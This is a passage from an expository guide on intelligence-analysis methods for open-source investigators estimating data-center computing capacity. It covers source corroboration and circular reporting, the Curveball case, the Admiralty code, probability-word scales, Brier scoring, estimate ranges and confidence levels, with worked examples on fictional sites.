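An analyst may decide first and invent the steps afterward. Dhami and Careless (2021), in *Development and Content Validation of the Analysis Support Guide*, note that intelligence analysts do not routinely work in a logical order, so a tidy table is unlikely to show accurately how they reasoned. The nine British analysts whose conclusions did not match their own grids give another reason for caution.

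But a rival's specialists need to know whether the evidence supports each step, not what the analyst was thinking, and they can check that support no matter when the analyst wrote the step down. Hindsight is a bigger problem for the last two columns of the table, because someone who already knows the answer can pick weak alternatives and list tests the finding has already passed. The investigator should fill in those columns before looking for the deciding evidence, and save a dated copy. The search log then provides the history that the table lacks.

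Another objection is that people skilled at reading images can't fully put that skill into words. Someone who has studied thousands of rooftops may recognize a chiller immediately but struggle to explain how. OHCHR and the Berkeley center suggest that investigators get help from qualified forensic specialists when comparing images, and they warn that untrained people can make mistakes when identifying a person from physical features. In court, an expert witness may testify about conclusions, while an ordinary witness is generally limited to facts they observed.

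A foreign government is unlikely to defer to the other side's expert, so the investigator should base the identification as far as possible on features that anyone can check. In an example note from Bellingcat and GLAN, the investigator identifies jets by their measured wingspan and distinctive characteristics. A note on Larkfield could describe "rectangular units, about 12 meters by 2.5, each with two rows of fans" and put the satellite image next to a manufacturer's photograph. Some of the analyst's skill can't be described this way, but a test can measure it. A colleague could give the analyst 50 images of known data centers, warehouses and factories in random order, and the team could publish the number of correct answers so that readers who can't see what the analyst sees at least know how often the analyst is right.

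The last objection is that nobody will read a full record. Five steps take up a large table, and an estimate of a country's computing capacity might need fifty. The usual remedy is to write in layers. ODNI wants the main message at the start, and Bellingcat and GLAN put their key findings at the top. They also postpone the most detailed geolocation report, which would show step by step how they established where an image was taken, until lawyers are considering using the investigation in particular proceedings.

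A compute estimate could have a one-page summary, then the table of steps, then the files. The investigator may leave routine steps out of the summary but should keep them in the table, because they cannot reliably predict which step an opponent will contest. If all three parts use the same numbering, a reader who doubts the words "probably for AI" in the summary can go straight to step 5 and from there to item 11.

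## Deciding whether sources corroborate one another

A careful reader of the Larkfield table can see how much depends on one satellite image. The same weakness is much harder to spot in published reports. A newspaper, a trade website and a paid database may all give the same figure for a data center's power because each took it, directly or indirectly, from one press release. This is circular reporting, in which several reports seem independent but come from one source. An investigator who mistakes it for corroboration will be too sure of the finding.

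### Checking the source, the file and the content

OHCHR and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center divide verification into three checks and ask investigators to compare the results.

To check the source, investigators try to trace an item to whoever made it or first posted it. They look at that person's posting history, income and ties to the people or groups under investigation. If someone posts about events in a country, for example, investigators check whether the person's other posts suggest they are there. Investigators also give more weight to texts written at the time of the events. They should describe the earliest version they have as the "first copy found online", because an earlier one may have disappeared or circulated by email.

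Investigators check the file for signs that someone has altered it. A photograph often contains metadata, such as when and where it was taken. Social media sites tend to strip or replace this information when they process an upload, so its absence proves little.

Investigators check an item's content by comparing what it shows with facts they can establish separately, such as the weather that day, the position of a building or the length of shadows at a given hour. They also check for internal consistency, meaning that an item, or a set of items from the same source, does not contradict itself. Finally, they look for external corroboration, which the protocol defines as information outside the item that "coincides with" its content and so supports it.

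That definition is too loose because it includes a repost, which coincides perfectly with the original but adds nothing. The protocol names circular reporting as a problem with online material but does not define it or explain how to detect it. It does tell investigators to examine a source's independence, but only from the parties to a conflict, not from the investigators' other sources. Someone could complete all three checks and still count one press release as four sources.

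The rule on internal consistency is also useful for judging corroboration, because it covers any body of information with the same provenance. Once an investigator knows that four reports have one origin, the rule applies to them, and their agreement shows only that nobody changed the story.

### What an unreliable source can contribute

Bellingcat and GLAN tell investigators that content from a biased or untrustworthy source may still be independently verifiable, and that they should judge it case by case. Suppose a partisan channel posts a video of smoke above an electrical substation, with a caption that blames the other side. An investigator can match the buildings to a satellite image, work out the hour from the shadows and look for the damage in a later image. The investigator can then use the video as evidence of a fire without trusting the channel, and leave open who caused it, because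 only the caption supports that claim.

Checking videos one at a time can't reveal whether the channel's choice of what to post is misleading. If it shows only the strikes that suit its side, the overall picture may be false even if every video is genuine. The person filming also chose when to stop recording, which is one reason the Berkeley Protocol recommends that investigators save the whole file and the material around it.

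Bellingcat and GLAN are much stricter about claims that investigators cannot examine. They confirm a civilian death toll only if they have direct evidence, such as images of death certificates, hospital papers or tombstones, that they can match with other footage or reports. They record estimates from charities and news organizations without commenting on their accuracy. The confirmed toll will often be lower than a charity's, but the two need not conflict, because the charity may have people in the area who can talk to families and hospital staff.

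### How Amnesty combines different kinds of evidence

Amnesty International often looks for sources that could be wrong for different reasons, as it did in *"Children"*, its June 2022 report on the Mariupol theater. On March 16, 2022, an explosion destroyed much of the theater, where hundreds of civilians were sheltering from the Russian siege of the city.

Amnesty's researchers interviewed more than 50 survivors and witnesses, about half of whom had been in the building or next to it. Its Evidence Lab authenticated photographs and videos that people had posted on social media or sent privately, and examined satellite images and radar data from before and after the attack. Someone had written the Russian word for "children" on the ground outside in letters large enough to read in a satellite image. Amnesty also commissioned a physicist, who modeled the explosion and estimated that it took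 400 to 800 kilograms of explosive. Amnesty concluded that Russian aircraft had most likely dropped two 500-kilogram bombs.

Each kind of evidence supported a different part of that conclusion. The images showed when the building was intact and how it collapsed, and the model narrowed down the possible weapons. The interviews helped address whether Ukrainian forces had been using the theater as a base, which satellite images could not settle, and Amnesty found no evidence that they had. The evidence was weakest on the death toll. Amnesty could say only that at least a dozen people had died and that the true number was probably much higher.

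People who sheltered together talk about what happened and watch the same news afterward, so fifty interviews with them are not fifty independent sources. A shared rumor could appear in many of the interviews, but it could not change a radar image. Adding another type of evidence therefore often strengthens a finding more than interviewing ten more witnesses.

### How much a second source adds

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that a data center has begun operating, then finds a report that it has. From experience, the investigator believes that such a report appears for 80% of operating sites and 20% of sites that are not operating, so the report is four times as likely if the data center is operating.

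Imagine 100 sites like this one. Twenty are operating, and 16 of those have a report. Of the 80 that are not operating, 16 also have a report. After one report, the chance that the claim is true is therefore 16 in 32, or 50%.

If a second report is equally good and independent, it appears in 80% of the 16 true cases and 20% of the 16 false ones. That leaves 12.8 true cases and 3.2 false ones, so the probability rises to 80%. If the second reporter copies the first, the second report appears in all 32 cases and the probability stays at 50%.

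The same calculation is shorter with odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Each independent report multiplies the odds by 4, and a copy leaves them unchanged. Two independent reports therefore bring the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%.

The investigator often does not know whether the second reporter copied the first. If there is an even chance of copying, the second report will appear in 90% of the true cases and 60% of the false ones, and the probability that the claim is true is 60%. This is closer to the figure for a pure copy than to that for an independent report, so even a moderate suspicion of copying should remove most of a source's weight.

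Numerical estimates need a different formula, because their authors seldom copy outright. They are more likely to share a method or an assumption, which makes their errors similar. Statisticians measure this similarity with the correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If n estimates have errors of the same typical size, and every pair has the same correlation, the average of all n is only as precise as the average of this many independent estimates:

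n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With six estimates and r = 0.5, the result is 6 / 3.5, or about 1.7. There are six estimates of the power of the data center in Abilene, Texas, for example, and together they could provide less information than two independent estimates. If each estimate is typically off by 20%, the average of six would be off by about 8% if they were independent, but by about 15% with r = 0.5. At that correlation, even a thousand estimates would count as just under two independent ones.

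In the formula, r is the correlation between the estimates' errors, not between the estimates themselves. Two excellent estimates will agree because both are close to the truth, so agreement alone does not show that they are dependent. To measure r, an investigator would need past estimates from the same methods for sites whose true power later became known, and few people have such data. The honest course is to state the assumed value of r and show how other values change the result. For six estimates, r = 0.2 gives an effective number of 3, and r = 0.8 gives 1.2. The formula also does not account for an error that shifts every estimate equally in the same direction, which averaging cannot remove.

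### Curveball

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies told policymakers that Iraq had mobile facilities for making biological weapons. The claim was false, but it helped to justify the 2003 invasion. President George W. Bush appointed a commission, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, which explained in its March 2005 report how the agencies had come to believe the claim.

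Nearly all the information came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed on what he said. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency distributed almost 100 reports from these interviews. The reports contained a lot of technical detail, but all of it came from him. The American agencies had little direct access to him, and the commission concluded that he had invented his account.

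Three other sources each provided a single report. One took back his statement in October 2003. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that another was a fabricator, but it did not recall his report, and analysts used it again in the estimate that October. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council about four sources, which sounded like strong corroboration.

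The commission found that the October estimate had failed to make clear to policymakers how heavily the agencies relied on Curveball, or how serious the doubts about him were. Two sentences would have been enough: "Almost all of this comes from one informant, whom we have not been able to question properly. Three other people have each given one report, and we believe one of them is lying."

A policymaker who read those two sentences would have known which man to ask about, but better records would not have exposed the lie. The commission also blamed the Defense Intelligence Agency for not trying to check Curveball's story, and analysts for dismissing early signs of trouble. The case shows why internal consistency is weak evidence, since one person can tell a reasonably consistent story a hundred times.

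### The Admiralty code

Military intelligence officers have a compact way to record how far they trust a report. British naval intelligence developed it during the Second World War, and it is still known as the Admiralty code. The version in NATO's *AJP-2.1*, the alliance's doctrine on intelligence procedures, uses these grades:

| Level | Letter for the source | Number for the content |
|---|---|---|
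| Highest | Completely reliable (A) | Completely credible (1) |
| Second | Usually reliable (B) | Probably true (2) |
| Third | Fairly reliable (C) | Possibly true (3) |
| Fourth | Not usually reliable (D) | Doubtful (4) |
| Lowest | Unreliable (E) | Improbable (5) |
| No basis for a grade | F | 6 |

A probably true report from a usually reliable source is graded B2. NATO wants officers to choose the letter for the source and the number for the report separately, so that the source's reputation does not affect the report's grade, or the reverse. The same principle lets Bellingcat use a propagandist's video, which might be graded E1 if investigators have fully verified its content.

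The best evidence on how people use the code is old. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, describes a US Army field exercise from the 1960s in which 87% of the graded reports had a matching letter and number, such as A1, B2 or C3. B2 alone made up 74%. Some matching is natural because good sources send more true reports. But if three-quarters of all reports have the same grade, the grade hardly helps a reader choose between them. In a follow-up with officers on an intelligence course, the officers' grades differed from the school's answers about 15% of the time for reliability and 49% of the time for the information itself. A flow chart to guide their choices did not help.

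In Samet's own experiment, 37 Army captains near the end of an intelligence course judged 100 pairs of reports. In each pair, one report had the better grade for source reliability and the other had the better grade for content. About three-quarters of the time, the captains thought the report with the better content grade was more likely to be true. When they turned the grades into probabilities, a drop of one level in content lowered the probability about as much as a drop of two levels in reliability.

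The captains broadly agreed on how to rank the combinations but disagreed widely about what the words meant. The probabilities they gave for "possibly true" (a rating of 3) ranged from 40% to 80%. If an officer writes a 3 to mean 40%, a reader may take it to mean 80%.

Samet also reported that only ten of the 37 treated the two grades as independent. Those ten said that a source graded A was no more likely to have sent a report graded 1 than one graded 5, which would be odd in practice. The low number is less damaging than it sounds, because the rule requires an officer to assess the source and the report separately, and someone can do that and still expect the grades to be related.

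Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) found a different problem when they showed 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts combinations of grades without any reports. The analysts rated E1 above A5 when asked how accurate the information was likely to be, and A5 above E1 when asked how trustworthy it was. For less extreme combinations, such as A3 and C1, the difference in rated accuracy disappeared, but the analysts still found information from the better source more trustworthy.

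Kelly and colleagues also asked some questions twice to see whether people gave the same answers. Earlier research had suggested that analysts were less consistent when the letter and number conflicted. Kelly and colleagues measured error differently and found that answers were least consistent when the two matched, so it is not clear that conflicting grades are the main problem.

The code has a more basic defect for judging corroboration, which is that it grades one report at a time and doesn't record the report's origin. Ten B2 reports from one informant look the same as ten B2 reports from ten informants. The US Army's version in Samet's day made this worse by defining a 1 as "confirmed by other sources". Samet asked what an officer should do if a few sources confirmed one another by repeating the same highly improbable story. NATO's current wording avoids that problem, but readers can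 no longer tell from a 1 whether anyone else has confirmed the report.

NATO has a separate rule for circular reporting. If a unit that intercepts radio messages includes part of an informant's report in its own, an analyst at headquarters will receive the informant's claim twice, once apparently from the radio. NATO therefore wants specialist units to report only what they collected themselves and leave analysts who can see everything to combine the reports. It also warns that intermediate offices may retransmit a single report many times.

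Samet proposed replacing the two grades with one number, the probability that the report is true given everything the officer knows. This would avoid vague words, but it would also hide the reason for the number, which a rival's specialists need. An audit file would do better to keep the source and the content separate, describe both in words, as American agencies do in their source descriptors, and add a line for the origin.

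### Drawing a source-dependency diagram

When there are more than three or four sources, a diagram is the easiest way to show their origins. The investigator starts with one specific claim, because two sources may be independent on one point and not on another. The investigator then places the reports that took the claim from each origin below that origin, and the reports that copied them one level further down. A question mark shows a link that the investigator suspects but can't establish.

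Here is a diagram for the claim that the fictional Larkfield data center will need 60 megawatts:

```
Operator's plans
├── Press release, January 2026: "60 megawatts"
│   ├── County newspaper
│   │   └── Trade website
│   └─?── Subscription database
└── Air-permit application, November 2024: 30 generators

Satellite image, March 2026: 40 chillers
└── Investigator's estimate from the cooling: 50 to 75 megawatts
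```

Six items appear to support the figure, but they all originate from either the operator or the satellite image. The permit application is stronger evidence than the newspaper because the operator prepared it for a different purpose and might face a penalty for false information. However, it is still the operator's own claim, and the operator may not have updated it if its plans changed after November 2024.

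Shared methods also belong in the diagram. Suppose the investigator adjusted the cooling model to fit power figures that the same operator had published for its other sites. If the operator routinely exaggerates, the model's estimates will be too high as well. The investigator should draw a dotted line from the operator to the cooling estimate and stop calling the estimate fully independent.

Shared control also makes sources less independent, which matters most when the subject is a government. A state that wanted to exaggerate its computing capacity could give the same false figure to a company, a ministry and a newspaper. None of the three would have copied another, so a diagram of who quoted whom would show three origins. NATO reminds analysts that they are a primary target for this kind of deception. If one authority can dictate what several sources publish, the investigator should put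 that authority at the top of the diagram, with a question mark if its involvement is only a possibility.

### When independence is unknown

Investigators can often find traces of copying, and shared mistakes are the best sign. Two people who separately look up a correct figure will write down the same one, but they are unlikely to misspell the same street name or confuse the same two units. Identical wording, the same unusual rounding and publication dates a few hours apart also suggest a common origin. The absence of these traces is weaker evidence that the sources are independent, because a writer may have rephrased the copied text or an editor may have corrected its mistakes.

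The simplest step is to ask the publisher where the figure came from. If the publisher does not answer, the investigator should say so and not count the source as corroboration. For Larkfield, the record might read: "The figure of 60 megawatts comes from the operator, and a newspaper and a trade website repeat it. A subscription database gives the same figure, but its publisher did not tell us the source, so we do not count it as corroboration. Our estimate of 50 to 75 megawatts, based on the cooling equipment, does not use the operator's figure and is consistent with it."

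"Multiple sources confirm" would be shorter, and Larkfield's operator could refute it with a single phone call to the newspaper.

If the investigator leaves out every doubtful source, the finding will look weaker than it is, because some of those sources will be independent. When the decision could depend on whether a source is independent, the investigator should report both results. In the earlier example, the report would say that the probability is 50% if the second report copied the first and 80% if it did not. A critic who prefers one figure then has to produce evidence about where the second report came from.

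## Stating how likely a finding is and the range of an estimate

A likelihood written as a number, such as 50% or 80%, is hard to misread. Most analysts would write "probably" or "a serious possibility" instead, and people can agree on a phrase like that while having very different odds in mind.

### "Serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who served on the board that approved the wording, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a few days after the estimate appeared, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which surprised the official because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they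 had in mind when they approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table that tied five terms to percentages. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. They kept "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted no adjectives in front of it. Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", objected that he was giving language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers would miss a careful writer's meaning anyway, which Kent admitted.

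A survey from the same year suggests that people interpret some expressions much more consistently than others. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to put percentages on 41 expressions. For "probably", 90% of the analysts were within 10 percentage points of the most common answer, 75%. For "serious possibility", only 49% were that close to the most common answer, and the answers ranged from about 25% to 95%. The policy officers consistently gave lower figures than the analysts, so they could read a warning as less likely than the analyst meant.

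### The 1976 trial of percentages

In January 1976, the US Defense Intelligence Agency began a trial in which analysts put a percentage on the judgments in selected reports, and a letter from A to C for their confidence in the sources. Pentagon officials had complained for years about vague estimates, and Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who took over the agency that May, thought that analysts should be able to use percentages if weather forecasters could. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, reconstructed the trial from declassified files and interviews. The agency asked 750 readers for their opinion. Most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages, but few liked the letters. In July the agency dropped the letters and extended the percentages to every major judgment in one series of short reports. It continued this until at least August 1977, and probably for about two years after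 that.

Marchio found nothing in the archives that definitively explains why the practice ended. The departure of its sponsors was probably among the main reasons. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Ellsworth, who had pressed for the trial, left in January 1977, and Wilson left seven months later. There was also little demand from readers. None of the 97 readers and producers of intelligence interviewed for an April 1977 study mentioned the trial as an example to follow. Some analysts worried that percentages would suggest more precision than their evidence allowed.

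Don Mathis, who wrote some of the reports, gave two further reasons: some analysts had too little training, and the agency did not consistently track whether their judgments proved right. The second was probably more serious, because without a record of results nobody could tell whether events analysts rated at 70% happened about 70% of the time. Neither side in the argument over percentages could therefore show that it was right.

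### The American and British scales

Both countries now tie words for likelihood to ranges of probability. ODNI requires analysts to use one of two equivalent sets of terms (the second is in brackets below). The British scale is from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| American term | Range | British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance (remote) | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% |
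| Very unlikely (highly improbable) | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely (improbable) | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance (roughly even odds) | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely (probable) | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely (highly probable) | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain (nearly certain) | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

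The American ranges share their end points, so an analyst who believes the chance is exactly 20% may choose either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". ODNI has no term for chances below 1% or above 99%. The British ranges have gaps between them. Defence Intelligence's *communicating probability* (2023) explains that the gaps are meant to avoid "a false impression of accuracy". A British analyst who thinks the chance is 38% or 50% has no term for it, and has to change the figure or choose the nearest term.

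The same word can also mean different things in different countries. A 42% chance is "unlikely" in Washington but a "realistic possibility" in London. Kent would have disliked the British phrase because it puts an adjective in front of "possibility", as the Yugoslav estimate did, although the British phrase, unlike the estimate's, comes with a range.

### How readers understand the terms

Readers need to see the numerical range next to the probability term. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested the terms that the UN's climate panel uses in three formats: alone, with a separate table of their meanings, and with the range in the sentence, as in "very likely (90% chance or greater)". Readers came closest to the intended meaning with the third format, both in that study and in a later one with samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. In a 2019 experiment that tested ODNI's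 scale in four formats, readers' interpretations matched the scale 66% of the time when the range was in brackets in the text, against 32% in the control group, so readers still misjudged the term about a third of the time with the range in front of them.

The result across languages is particularly useful for a record that a rival state will read. "55–80%" stays the same in translation, but a translator has to choose a Chinese word for "likely", and that choice may change the probability a reader infers.

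Another approach is to set the ranges to match what readers already take the words to mean. Two studies, one of the public reading about climate science and one of professional intelligence analysts, found that scales built this way communicated better. The UK government says similar research informed its choice of terms.

Dhami (2018) found that intelligence analysts use a wide variety of phrases for probability, and use some of them differently from the official definitions. In Britain, PHIA, the office responsible for the scale, tells analysts to explain any wording for probability that is not on the scale. That rule is sensible for outside investigators too, because everyday phrases can be ambiguous. In a public quiz that Kucharski analyzed in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, people split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" meant a higher probability.

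### Scoring the analysts

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims prove true. Nobody can judge it from one claim, since an event with a 20% chance will sometimes happen. Researchers therefore collect many claims and usually start with the Brier score. For each claim, they take the stated probability as a number from 0 to 1, subtract 1 if the claim was true or 0 if it was false, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

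Suppose an analyst gave the chance that each of five fictional data centers would be running by June:

| Site | Stated chance | Running by June? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| B | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| C | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| D | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| E | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The errors add up to 0.64, and the average is 0.128. Site C accounts for most of the total. If the analyst had said 95% for that site, its error would have been 0.90 and the average 0.21, so being confident and wrong makes the score much worse.

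Five claims are far too few to measure calibration, and even 20 provide little evidence. If a perfectly calibrated analyst makes 20 independent claims, each with 80% confidence, 16 will be true on average, but anything from 13 to 19 would be normal.

The best evidence from real intelligence work comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts made by 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given numerical probabilities in internal drafts but not in the finished reports. Two outside experts determined what had happened. The average Brier score was 0.074, and 94% of the forecasts gave a probability above 50% for an event that happened or below 50% for one that did not.

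The researchers also split the score into parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

Uncertainty is the score someone would get by forecasting the events' overall frequency every time, so it depends only on how often the events happened. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separated the events that happened from those that didn't. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. Its square root, which is easier to interpret, was about 13 percentage points. Most of that gap came from underconfidence, meaning that the analysts' probabilities were more cautious than their knowledge justified. Making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90%, cut the gap to about 5 points. But Mandel and Barnes derived the correction from the same forecasts, and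 they advise other agencies not to copy it without studying their own forecasts.

About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague to score as right or wrong. Including them with partial marks raised the average to 0.090, which is still good. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found good calibration and some underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts expressed in words.

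Surveys of officials show much worse results. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials at four defense colleges, drawn from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries. Each official estimated how likely 30 to 40 statements about world affairs were to be true. When they said 90%, the statement was true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and most of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything. They also tended to believe whatever the question proposed. Some questions had two opposite versions, such as whether ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram or the reverse, and the average probabilities for the two versions added up to 110%.

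A randomly chosen group of officials first spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence. They scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not (lower is better). That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, but they still did worse than if they had always said 50%.

The two sets of results are less contradictory than they seem, because the studies were done under different conditions. The officials answered quickly on subjects the researchers had chosen, while the Canadians wrote about regions they knew and managers reviewed their work. Neither study tested whether those differences explain the gap. Evidence from the United States is mixed. Stastny and Lehner scored 99 forecasts in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018), and Friedman describes the results as showing overconfidence in some areas and underconfidence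 in others. Stastny and Lehner had readers turn the analysts' words into numbers, so the scores partly reflect how those readers understood the words.

A reader can't assume that a given analyst's 80% is too high or too low, and usually has no record of the analyst's past accuracy to check. Most intelligence organizations do not track their accuracy, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). An outside investigator can start a record in a spreadsheet, as long as each entry has a date, a probability and a description of what would make the claim true or false.

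### The charge of false precision

People who prefer to state likelihood in words say that an analyst who gives a figure like 65% claims to know more than they do. Some analysts had this worry in 1976, and the British government gives it as its reason for preferring words today. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asked how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction.

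Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this with 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a band and measured how much the Brier score worsened. If the extra detail were only noise, rounding should not have worsened the score.

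| Bands | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| ODNI's seven | 0.7% worse | 6.1% worse |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three, such as low, moderate and high | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two, such as "we assess" or its absence | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters are the 2% of forecasters who had performed best each year. A few questions inflate their average losses; the median loss with ODNI's bands was only 1.7%. They lost much more with equal bands because those bands are too wide near 0% and 100%. For example, a forecast of 2% becomes 7%.

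For an ordinary analyst, a loss of 0.7% is a weak argument against ODNI's words. But the loss in practice is probably larger, because the test assumes that every reader takes a word to mean the middle of its band, and the experiments with readers show that many do not. The result also comes from predictions that people made an average of 76 days before the question closed, and it may not apply in the same way to hidden facts, such as how many chips are in a building.

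Using words instead of percentages doesn't seem to prevent overconfidence either. When Friedman had some of the officials answer with terms such as "likely", the statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68% of the time. Using numbers also doesn't necessarily hurt a forecaster's credibility more than using words after a mistake. In experiments published in 2017 and 2018, people judged forecasters who had called an event improbable before it happened. They found those who had said "20%" or "10–30%" more credible than those who had said "unlikely".

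Vague words have also done harm. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Friedman and colleagues recount that Kennedy took this to mean the odds were good and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion.

On balance, an investigator should give the number and may add a word, as in "likely (about 70%)". Multiples of 5 are precise enough for most purposes, and three-quarters of the tournament forecasts were multiples of 5. Finer steps are worth keeping near 0% and 100%, because a 5% risk is five times as large as a 1% risk. If the evidence supports only a range, such as 60–75%, the investigator can give that range. A finding's confidence level is separate from its likelihood.

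### Ranges for quantities

"The data center is running" is either true or false, so the investigator can state its likelihood with one probability. The data center's power could have many values, so the investigator has to describe how the probability is spread over them, usually by giving a central value and a 90% range. The record should define both. The central value may be the median, which the true figure is equally likely to be above or below, or the mean, which is the average of the possible values weighted by their probability. The range should normally leave a 5% chance that the true figure is below it and a 5% chance that it is above.

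Readers can misjudge probabilities if they see a range without knowing the shape of the error. Suppose an investigator estimates that a fictional site, Elm Fork, uses 30 megawatts, with a 90% range of 10 to 90. The range runs from a third of the estimate to three times the estimate, as often happens when an estimate is the product of several uncertain numbers. If the error follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a multiplicative scale), the chance that Elm Fork exceeds 50 megawatts is about 22%. A reader who sees only "10 to 90 megawatts" may assume a symmetrical curve centred on 50 and conclude that the chance is 50%. If an agreement set a limit of 50 megawatts, that reader would consider a violation more than twice as likely as the investigator does.

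The shape also affects totals. Elm Fork's median is 30 megawatts, but its mean is 37.5, because the high values are further from the median than the low ones. For ten such sites, the expected total is 375 megawatts, not 300. Adding up the ends of the ten ranges gives 100 to 900, which is right only if all ten estimates are wrong in the same direction and to the same degree. If the errors are independent, the 90% range for the total is roughly 250 to 540. An investigator who records a national total therefore has to state what they assumed about shared errors.

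Ranges need scoring too. Of 20 ranges at 90%, about 18 should contain the true value. An analyst could pass that test with very wide ranges, so statisticians also use a score that adds the width of the range to a penalty if the true value falls outside it. Lower scores are better. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the true value and the nearer end. If Elm Fork turned out to use 40 megawatts, a range of 10 to 90 would score 80. A range of 20 to 38 would score 18 plus 40, or 58, which is better even though the range misses the true value by 2 megawatts.

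Finally, a range covers only the errors that the investigator put into the calculation. Elm Fork's assumes that the building is a data center. If there is a 10% chance that it is a warehouse with almost no computers, the true figure has only an 81% chance of being between 10 and 90 megawatts (90% of 90%). As with the claims about Horinger, the investigator should state the two doubts separately instead of widening the range:

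"We put the chance that Elm Fork is a data center at 90%. If it is, our median estimate of its IT power is 30 megawatts, with a 5% chance that the true figure is below 10 and a 5% chance that it is above 90. The errors in this estimate multiply rather than add. Allowing for both uncertainties, the chance that the site's IT power exceeds 50 megawatts is about 20%."

On ODNI's scale, an analyst could call that last figure either "very unlikely" or "unlikely".

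## Stating confidence separately, or declining to grade it

An official who reads that Elm Fork has about a 20% chance of exceeding 50 megawatts doesn't know how easily new evidence could change that figure. One more satellite image might raise it to 60%, or another year of work might leave it unchanged. American intelligence agencies use confidence levels to tell readers this. Other organizations use a grid, a legal threshold or carefully chosen verbs. Bellingcat and GLAN forbid their investigators to grade findings.

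### Two judgments of 50%

Suppose investigators estimate a 50% chance that Elm Fork is running. They have no evidence about its operation, and chose the figure because about half the region's data centers of that age are running. They also estimate 50% for Stony Creek, another fictional site, but there they have a year of thermal images, as well as grid records and the owner's statements to investors. That evidence is good, but it conflicts. The images show that some of the cooling equipment is warm, yet the owner tells investors that the site is still empty.

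The two figures are the same, but an official who can wait should treat them differently. Suppose a thermal image of Elm Fork would show heat 90% of the time if the site is running and 10% of the time if it is idle. After seeing the image, the investigators would put the chance that the site is running at 90% or 10%. At Stony Creek, heat from a steelworks next door blurs the images, and another image would move the figure only to 55% or 45%. An official who is about to accuse both owners of breaking an agreement should wait for the image of Elm Fork, but would gain very little by waiting for another of Stony Creek.

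A confidence level is meant to convey this difference. An analyst following ODNI's rules might write: "There is a roughly even chance that Elm Fork is running. We have low confidence in this judgment, because we have no evidence about the site's operation."

ODNI forbids combining a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in one sentence, so the analyst has to use two. The ideas are easy to confuse in everyday English. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print*, a commentary on an American intelligence estimate, gives the example of someone who is "highly confident" that New England will win the Super Bowl and means only that a win is likely. An official who reads "we judge with low confidence that the site is probably running" could conclude that the site probably isn't running.

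Agencies still state confidence and likelihood in the same sentence. In January 2025 the CIA announced that it judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin of the Covid-19 pandemic was more likely than a natural one. A hurried reader could have thought the agency doubted a research-related origin.

### A scale without a definition

The rule that analysts state confidence and likelihood in separate sentences dates from 2013, when confusing statements of confidence had frustrated senior officials. Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, imposed it on the President's Daily Brief and the work of the National Intelligence Council, which writes the government's main estimates. ODNI included the rule in its 2015 directive. The National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, recounts this history in a paper (2024) and found that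 the rule had not ended the confusion. ODNI released the paper in 2024 under freedom-of-information law, but its information dates from April 2019.

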